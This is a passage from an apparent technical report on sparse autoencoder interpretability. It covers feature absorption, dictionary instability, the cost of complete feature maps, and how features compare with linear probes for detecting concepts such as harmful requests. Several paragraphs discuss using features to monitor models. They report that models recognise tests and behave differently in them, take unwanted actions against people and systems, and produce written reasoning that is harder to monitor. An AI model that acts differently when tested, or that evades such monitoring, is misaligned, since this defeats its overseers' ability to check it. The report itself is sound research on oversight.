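The sparsity penalty rewards absorption, the silencing of a general feature by a more specific one. To see why, change the direction of "Golden Gate Bridge" in the toy dictionary to (0.6, 0.8, 0), which also has length one, and leave "bridge" and "San Francisco" as they were. There are two exact ways to write the activation (0.6, 0.8, 0):

bridge 0.6, San Francisco 0.8 (L1 penalty 1.4)

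Golden Gate Bridge 1.0 (L1 penalty 1.0)

Training favours the second. The reading then omits "bridge", even though the activation has a component of 0.6 along the bridge direction that a later layer could use. Replacing L1 with another form of sparsity does not remove the problem, because counting active features also favours the second, which has one active feature instead of two.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that the L1 penalty favours it whenever one concept implies another. Their example is the word "short", which implies "starts with S". Let the feature for "short" take over a share δ of the "starts with S" direction, and let the "starts with S" feature weaken by the same share whenever "short" is present. The reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. When both concepts are present, the two strengths add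 up to 2 − δ, so the average penalty is

p_both·(2 − δ) + p_general,

where p_both is how often the two occur together and p_general how often the general concept occurs alone. In their artificial data these were 5% and 20%, so the penalty falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The proof allows the absorbing feature's direction to grow longer than one. If we hold it at length one, the penalty with full absorption is about 0.27, which is still lower than 0.30.

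Chanin and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the artificial data. When the data had four independent concepts, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific concept occurred only together with a general one, the general concept's feature did not activate whenever the specific one was active. Letting the general concept's strength vary slightly produced partial absorption. Its feature activated at 0.22 when the true strength was 1, and did not activate when the true strength was 0.75. A feature that is weakly active in a reading can therefore represent a concept that is present at full strength.

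To look for absorption in a real model, the researchers tested the first letter of a word, a concept with undisputed answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts listing words with their first letters, trained a probe for each letter, and found the features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries that best matched each probe. One feature in layer 3 appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S-words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word.

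Another feature, active on variants of the word "short", had taken its place. Its direction overlapped with the S probe only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing it damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers first deleted the part of its direction that lay along the probe, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was evidently getting the first letter from a feature that most people would label "short".

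Their absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. A word counts if none of the main features for its letter activate and one other feature, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. This probably underestimates the problem, since it misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token. Absorption appeared in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it.

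Because of absorption, a feature's failure to activate on a single token is weak evidence that the concept is absent. The gaps are also hard to predict. A feature labelled "being tested" could activate on most tests but not on one familiar kind, because the dictionary has a narrower feature for that kind.

### Splitting and nested dictionaries

A general feature can also disappear altogether. In feature splitting, a "punctuation" feature in a small dictionary is replaced in a larger one by separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". They do not consider such splits necessarily harmful, because both features are easy to identify.

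A dictionary with enough room will learn combinations of concepts, even if the model handles the concepts separately, and this makes its features harder to interpret. Suppose the text describes shapes in ten colours and ten forms. A dictionary with 20 features represents a red triangle with "red" and "triangle", each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A dictionary with 100 features, one for each combination, needs only "red triangle" at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41, so training favours the combinations. The larger dictionary has no feature for triangles in general, and somebody watching one of its ten triangle features would miss triangles in the other nine colours.

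In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily" or "Sue", which had features of their own. The larger dictionary was more detailed, but its general feature for female words was less reliable.

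Their remedy is to nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features were trained to reconstruct each activation on their own, as were the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at all five sizes. In the toy example, suppose "bridge" and "San Francisco" belong to the first group and "Golden Gate Bridge" to the second. If "Golden Gate Bridge" absorbs the other two, the first group reconstructs (0.6, 0.8, 0) as (0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Switching "bridge" and "San Francisco" back on removes that error. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature can then represent any information the model has about this particular bridge beyond those two concepts.

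With an average of 40 active features per token, Bussmann and colleagues obtained these results:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training the nested dictionaries took about 50% longer, but on almost all the reported measures they improved or held steady as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse. This is strong evidence that absorption comes largely from the training objective and that a simple change can reduce it. But the absorption measure covers only first letters, and people still choose the group sizes, so a general concept that misses the early groups is less protected from absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting does not fully resolve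 these faults.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts, such as weekdays arranged in a circle, may have no single direction for a dictionary to recover. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such representations for calendar arithmetic.

The penalty that produces absorption also favours splitting a circle into separate features. Suppose the days of the week lie on a unit circle, with Monday due east at (1, 0) and Tuesday a seventh of the way round at (0.62, 0.78). Two features, "east" and "north", describe Tuesday exactly at a penalty of 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40, but a single feature for Tuesday does so at a penalty of 1. If the dictionary has room, it will therefore tend to learn one feature per day. Each feature will look interpretable,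 but the list of features won't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such shapes, including those for colours, temperatures and years, in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a curve or surface on which nearby points have similar meanings. When the researchers moved an activation from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's output changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does. Ideally, a dictionary would represent each shape with a small fixed group of features, about as many as the dimensions the shape occupies. All five types of autoencoder they tried instead spread each shape over many partly redundant features, each active over a limited region.

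Most of the dictionaries, for example, represented years with features that were active every tenth year and features for particular decades. "1987" would then be split across several features, none of them labelled with that year. Quantities are a particular problem because a feature can weaken while the quantity increases. As a temperature rises, for instance, the feature for mild weather turns off and another turns on.

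Bhalla and colleagues propose grouping features after training by which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Their method, borrowed from the physics of magnets, separates these direct relationships from the effect of features that are active all the time. It recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the grouping.

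The evidence for the shapes themselves is still disputed. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether activations that lie between two weekdays have moved round the circle or have only been shifted by the surrounding text. To tell these apart, it takes tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and swaps in each of the seven days, leaving the rest unchanged. If, as its title suggests, the days are separate spokes, one feature per day would describe them better than the circle implies.

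### Dictionaries from different random starts

The activations alone do not determine the dictionary, which also depends heavily on the random weights from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space but should not be taken for a complete list of the features the model uses.

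Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured which features recur. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction whose dot product with it was at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them.

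The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. They were active less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less. Two people reading the same token with different dictionaries would therefore see partly different features, but would be more likely to agree on the ones that contribute most.

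Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. L1 dictionaries were much more stable, and in one setting 81% of their features almost always recurred. But they explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89% for the main TopK dictionaries.

Much of the remaining disagreement seems to come from concepts that share a small region of the space. Axes for the same plane can be drawn at any angle, and the angle may differ between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which 80 concepts had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region, or subspace, though their individual directions differed. This fits Bhalla and colleagues'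 account, in which several sets of features can cover one curve equally well, but it does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

The number of active features also affects stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries at each of three settings on Pythia-70M. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the dictionary recurred in all three runs. This fell to 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256, partly because most features in the 256 setting were rarely or never active. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stability fell as more features were active, but less sharply. Chanin and colleagues, however, found more absorption with fewer active features. Reducing the number of active features may therefore make a dictionary more stable but cause its general features to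 miss more cases where they apply, though these studies used different models and dictionaries.

Training many dictionaries to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues show that a single run contains much of the information needed to identify them. They built a classifier from six statistics, such as how often a feature is active and how closely other directions in the dictionary surround its own. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time. To their surprise, features in crowded regions were more likely to recur across runs. A reading could include the classifier's score beside each label.

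Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief additional training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable features. However, pooling features across runs is unlikely to fix absorption. Training favors leaving "bridge" inactive when "Golden Gate Bridge" is active, so the "bridge" feature may have the same gap in every run.

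## How much of a model has been mapped, and what a full map would take

A concept can also be missing from a reading because the dictionary is too small to include a feature for it. Nobody knows how many concepts a large language model represents, or what share of them a dictionary covers. But researchers have measured how coverage grows with dictionary size, and their results allow a rough estimate of what a near-complete map would take.

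### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Many features in the two larger dictionaries were dead, which here means that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Working features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
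| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many working ones. This count can miss some features for rare concepts, because any feature that stays inactive throughout the sample is counted as dead. A good feature for something that comes up once in 50 million tokens has about an 82% chance of being missed this way. Most of the dead features were probably still useless, since OpenAI's researchers avoided nearly all dead features in a dictionary about half the size of the largest one by changing the training.

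The number of working features also overstates the number of concepts, because some of the growth in larger dictionaries is feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other features were new, such as a group for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries. The researchers found nothing like it among the nearest features in the smallest.

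To measure coverage more directly, Templeton and colleagues picked families of concepts and looked for a feature that matched each member. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five strongest features at the last token. The model wrote a label for each feature from the text on which it was active, and a person judged whether any of the labels singled out the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but the same label with "especially" in place of "such as" just passed.

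Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But even in their largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because a feature would be missed if it was poorly labeled or ranked below the top five. Still, the dictionary evidently lacked features for many things the model knew, including some as well known as London boroughs.

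### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

Whether a concept has its own feature depends mostly on how often it comes up. Templeton and colleagues checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. Common names nearly always had a feature, rare ones usually didn't, and larger dictionaries included rarer names. In all four categories, a name had an even chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below one occurrence per *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of working features. With 12 million working features, a concept therefore has an even chance if it comes up about once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens, the same chance would take roughly a billion working features.

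The training loss helps explain this. Suppose a rare chemical comes up once in a billion tokens, and a feature for it would remove 10 units of squared error each time. That averages 0.00000001 units per token. Splitting a San Francisco feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens might remove only another 0.1 units each time, but that averages 0.000001 units per token, a hundred times as much. A dictionary with limited room will therefore split common concepts more finely before it includes a feature for the chemical.

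Templeton and colleagues estimated frequencies by searching for each name with a space on either side, which miscounts words like "lead" that have other meanings. They also couldn't tell whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on its frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's, because the two were very similar. If it depends on the dictionary's text, researchers can get a feature for a rare concept such as "being tested" by adding many examples of it to that text, without training a billion features. If it depends on the model's text, the extra examples will help less.

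A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state could together specify New York City. A reading containing both would be correct, but a person searching the labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

The rule about rarity also implies that the computation needed rises steeply with the number of features. If each concept has to appear in the training text a fixed number of times, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of features, and the computation grows in proportion to the two multiplied together. Going from 12 million working features to a billion would multiply both by about 83, and the computation by about 7,000. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features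 than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They expected that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had.

### Larger models, more layers and less data

A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per feature. When they replaced that layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features.

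Since then, the public collections have grown mainly by covering more layers and more models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights in total. *Qwen-Scope*, one of the largest open releases of 2026, covers every layer of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its dictionaries have about 33,000 to 131,000 features each, with 50 or 100 active per token.

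Covering every layer takes a lot of weights, even at these widths. In Qwen3.5-27B, an activation has 5,120 dimensions and each dictionary has about 82,000 features, so the encoder and decoder for one layer contain about 840 million weights. All 64 layers need about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet holds for much smaller dictionaries, a concept has to come up about once in 82,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, to have an even chance of getting a feature, and most London boroughs come up less often than that.

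Training on less text would reduce the compute all of this takes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how much text a dictionary needs. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on three models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token version with as few as 5 million tokens, and generally very close with 25 million. Single features trained on less text also detected chosen concepts about as accurately. Extra text did not consistently reduce absorption or improve the scores of feature labels.

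The features themselves took longer to settle. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens of training, compared with 29% after 50 million. Even full training runs on the same text produce partly different features, so a perfect match is not a realistic standard. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on a random part of the text will approach the same features as one trained on all of it, but only if a single best set of features exists and training can find it. Earlier theoretical results give reasons to doubt that a single best set exists.

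These savings probably won't extend to rare concepts. The two dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues discuss in most detail have about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and how well such dictionaries reconstruct an activation depends largely on common concepts. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens is more likely than not to be missing from a sample of 5 million. Choosing the text more carefully may help. When the researchers selected activations that were as different from one another as possible, rather than at random, the feature labels scored higher in 79% of comparisons, though reconstruction got worse.

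### What a full map would need

To build a near-complete map of the concepts active in its newest model whenever it writes, and to do so within a year or two, an AI company would have to find rare concepts in every layer, keep the map current as the model changed, and have someone check its labels. The map would also have to take little enough compute to run as the model writes, and the company would need a way to tell whether the map was complete.

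The number of concepts is a guess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that even a small model may have a billion or more. Take a model with 100 layers and activations of 10,000 dimensions, a little narrower than GPT-3. In a dictionary of a billion features for one layer, each feature needs 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder:

2 × 1,000,000,000 × 10,000 = 20 trillion weights

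The dictionary for one layer would have 20 trillion weights, which would take up 40 terabytes at two bytes each. A standard transformer with 100 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 12 × 100 × 10,000² = 120 billion weights, so the dictionary would be nearly 170 times the size of the model.

To train a one-billion-feature dictionary for one layer of a model at the GPT-4 dictionary's 2,500 tokens per feature, a company would need 2.5 trillion tokens. Running the encoder alone over that text takes about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training the model itself on 10 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²⁴, so mapping one layer takes about seven times as much computation as training the model, and mapping 100 layers takes about 700 times as much. The activations for one layer would fill 50 petabytes, nearly half the storage used for all of Gemma Scope 2, unless the company generated and discarded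 them during training.

Using the map also takes a lot of computation. The encoder has to compare each activation with a billion directions, which takes 10 trillion multiplications per layer. The model needs only about 120 billion to process a token through all its layers, so reading a single layer would take over 80 times as much computation as running the model.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that a mixture of experts could reduce this. A small network would first pick the relevant part of the dictionary, and the encoder would search only that part. If it searched one part in a thousand, reading a layer would add about 8% to the computation needed to run the model, and reading all 100 layers would take about eight times as much computation as running it. But all the weights would still need to be stored, and whenever the small network picked the wrong part, the reading would omit the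 concept without any sign of an error.

Covering every layer also makes the readings very long. At their longer setting, Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for Qwen3.5-27B give 100 active features per token in each of 64 layers. That makes 6,400 entries per token, or 64 million for a 10,000-token transcript. Many entries will repeat from layer to layer because the residual stream carries information forward. Merging the repeats requires matching features between separately trained dictionaries, which is error-prone. Templeton and colleagues suspect that models spread some features over several layers. If so, a dictionary for one layer will capture only part of such a feature, however large the dictionary is.

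The map also goes out of date, because companies keep training their models after the first release and each round changes the activations. The autoencoder may not need complete retraining each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If dictionary features behave similarly, most of an old map will still apply. The parts that need updating are likely the ones a safety evaluator most wants, since they reflect what the new training changed.

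Labelling a billion features is practical only if language models do nearly all of it. In the usual detection test, a scoring model is given 100 passages of 32 tokens each, so testing every feature once would take 3.2 trillion tokens per layer. Repeating the test ten times to reduce sampling noise would take 32 trillion. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 8,000 working years, so people could check only a small sample and the features that matter most.

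It is also unclear how anyone would know that the map was finished. One common measure compares the model's prediction loss with its real activations, with the dictionary's reconstructions, and with zeros. If these losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the dictionary recovers 7.6 of the 8 units between the best and the worst, or 95%. Bushnaq (2024) objected in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such percentages understate how much is missing, because the last small reductions in loss take most of the training. He estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to convert loss to computation accurately.

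An excellent score on Bushnaq's measure would not show whether the dictionary covered rare concepts, because they barely affect the average loss. The borough test measures coverage more directly, but the result depends on who chooses the list. A fairer version would sample from everything the model can correctly answer questions about, from common topics to very rare ones, and check the matching features on fresh text. Researchers have not agreed on such a test, so a company could spend the money and still not know which concepts its map left out.

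On these figures, nobody will produce a full map of a frontier model in the next year or two by making current dictionaries bigger. That would require an algorithm that uses hundreds of times less compute, or a discovery that models use far fewer than a billion separate concepts. Such an algorithm could arrive quickly, because AI systems now do a growing share of research, but researchers would still need a way to test whether a map is complete.

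### Watching for chosen concepts

A company that only wants to know about certain concepts has a far easier task. Computing 1,000 features for one layer of the same imaginary model takes 10 million multiplications per token, less than 0.01% of what the model itself uses. Computing 1,000 features in each of the 100 layers adds less than 1%. One person could test 1,000 features in about six months, spending an hour on each.

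A company that monitors a model only for chosen concepts can use a dictionary much smaller than a full map, as long as it includes those concepts. Once the company has found their features, it can leave the rest of the dictionary out of its monitoring. The pipeline that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview worked largely from a list of chosen concepts.

Because of absorption, the list must also include any narrower features that take over from a general one, and somebody has to notice that they exist. A larger difficulty is that people choose the list, so it covers the problems they have already thought of. Anthropic added features that staff noticed in transcripts, but this helps only with concepts that the dictionary already covers.

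A partial dictionary can still reveal something nobody was looking for, but only a near-complete one would justify concluding that the model was *not* representing a concept when it wrote a particular answer. An evaluator who wants to rule out deception by finding no deception features in a transcript needs a full dictionary, or at least good evidence that the dictionary covers everything related to deception.

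### What the leading teams now work on

Amodei's target was less ambitious than a full map. In the same April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A company could in principle meet this target with a good watch-list and some other tools, if most problems involve concepts that people can name in advance. The target would still need its own completeness test, which would have to define what counts as a problem and measure how often the tools miss one.

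Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both since moved away from trying to map everything. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. The team would work on specific safety problems and judge its methods by whether they helped.

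Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was part of their reasoning. The team spent much of 2024 on them and compared them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Looking back, Nanda and colleagues felt they had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could make any activation readable. The reconstruction error was substantial and showed no sign of disappearing, and nobody could say how small it needed to be. The team learned more from trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, where several results were poor. They concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unexpected things, but that someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

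They also thought that AI had changed. Models had begun to show behavior worth studying directly, such as recognizing tests and acting differently in them, while most existing interpretability methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. When Anthropic wanted to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most effective method used a direction obtained by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the search for near-complete understanding had been useless for this. That is only one case, and a dictionary adds least when researchers already know which concept they want, as they did here.

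Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team used to aim to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not mention in its output and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, alongside some basic science.

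Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than the failings of dictionaries. Models have carried out unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators want to know what led to them. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So demand for reading models' activations is growing, but a complete reading is no longer either team's main goal.

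Anthropic has recently put some of its effort into tools far smaller than a dictionary. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers using a single table of weights per layer. For activations of 10,000 dimensions, a table that turns one activation into another of the same size has 100 million weights, while a billion-feature dictionary has 20 trillion. Work on dictionaries has continued at a smaller scale. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented a sparse autoencoder for averages over a whole turn of a conversation, which would avoid a separate reading at every token.

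*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the case for the change, arguing that judging interpretability by practical results eventually crowds out understanding. Methods that study a model's internals take extra work, and they survive only if they beat simpler methods that don't look inside, whether or not they explain anything. In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only work likely to prove useful within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues describe ambitious work as one bet among several and claim that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. They don't claim that ambitious work is useless or should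 stop.

The historical analogy is weak evidence either way, since most curiosity-driven projects do not lead to discoveries like Newton's. A better argument for continuing is that none of the tools that take fewer resources can show that a concept is absent, and we would want that assurance before trusting a model with something dangerous. But this argument supports making a complete map, and a dictionary ten times larger that is still incomplete would not provide that assurance.

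Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks a fuller map is possible without dictionaries. He argues that the field trained dictionaries to untangle neurons that were mostly not tangled. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

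If he is right, much of the sum above is unnecessary. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, the model already computes their activity, and everyone can agree on when the list is complete. Labeling would still be necessary, but for millions of items instead of billions per layer. He acknowledges that his percentages depend on where he sets the thresholds. They also conflict with Templeton and colleagues' finding that randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet were clearly harder to interpret than randomly chosen features. He attributes such differences to better tools and newer models.

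A complete list of neurons would still leave out some concepts. By Cammarata's own account, a network with less room has neurons for coarser categories, such as one car neuron that covers many kinds of car. A rare concept may then have no neuron of its own and appear only as a combination of several, just as New York City can appear as a combination of features in a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches.

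## Tests against labelled concepts and simple baselines

When people have labelled which texts contain a concept, researchers can check whether a feature is active on those texts and inactive on the rest. They can also check whether a simpler method, usually a linear probe trained on labelled examples, detects the concept better from the same activations.

Many of these experiments use a metric called AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. If a method gives three harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones scores of 0.5 and 0.1, it ranks the harmful request higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so its AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

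### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features could detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and used jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that did not appear in training.

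On this second set, the probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single feature could fit even the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the dictionaries on chat text closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected features to do well here because a probe can rely on any accidental difference between the training collections, whereas a classifier built on a few features for things like danger or violence should be less prone to this error.

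Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe trained on the real activations. The researchers could not tell how much of the remaining gap came from badly learned features and how much from harmful intent not being a simple combination of a few concepts.

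Features did help reveal a formatting difference between the two collections. Early on, one of the features that best separated them seemed to be for question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The probe benefited too, since it would presumably have learned the same shortcuts.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the result implies about dictionaries, arguing that even a flawless one might not produce classifiers that generalize better than a probe. Nanda replied that a small gap would not have worried him, but that one this large suggested the dictionary had not found the right concepts. Another reader pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's "harmful intent", and that only the probe learns the benchmark's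 version. That version is the one that matters for catching harmful requests. A mismatch could still be informative to someone studying how the model itself sorts requests, but there is no way to tell from this experiment whether the concepts differ or the feature is poor.

### More than a hundred datasets

Harmful intent is only one concept, and perhaps an awkward one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and happy tweets. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task they picked the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them.

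Trying many dictionaries and reporting the best test score makes dictionaries look better than they are. To avoid this, the researchers imagined a practitioner who uses validation data to choose among five ordinary methods, and tested whether adding feature classifiers to the options would improve results on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would choose features for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without them. Features also did not help on average when examples were few or one class was rare. For tests with corrupted labels or a different kind of text, the researchers compared features directly with an ordinary probe, and the probe was better overall.

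A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French. It was not active on the French phrase at all, so someone relying on it would miss mentions of living rooms in French text. Another feature worked but had the wrong label. It was the best feature for recognizing places in Italy, scoring 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would not have found it.

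Earlier work at Anthropic found that features had a slight advantage on one dataset when classifiers used each feature's maximum value over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. Classifiers that used features from only the last token had beaten the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets, and taking the maximum raised this to 19.6%. But the ordinary methods still used only the last token. When the researchers added to the ordinary methods a probe that learns which tokens to focus on, the features' share of wins fell to 8.7%. They write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative.

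Results were more mixed on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, but it often disagreed with the dataset's labels. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models put the share of wrong labels at 25%. An ordinary probe could also find such errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences. This is probably because a probe fitted to wrong labels learns some of the mistakes, while the dictionary was trained without labels.

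### Trusting the published label

Kantamneni and colleagues used labelled examples to choose their features, but a person searching a reading usually has only the feature labels. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both situations on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and had GPT-4o mini write texts containing them. They also included near misses, which were texts that used a related word in another sense.

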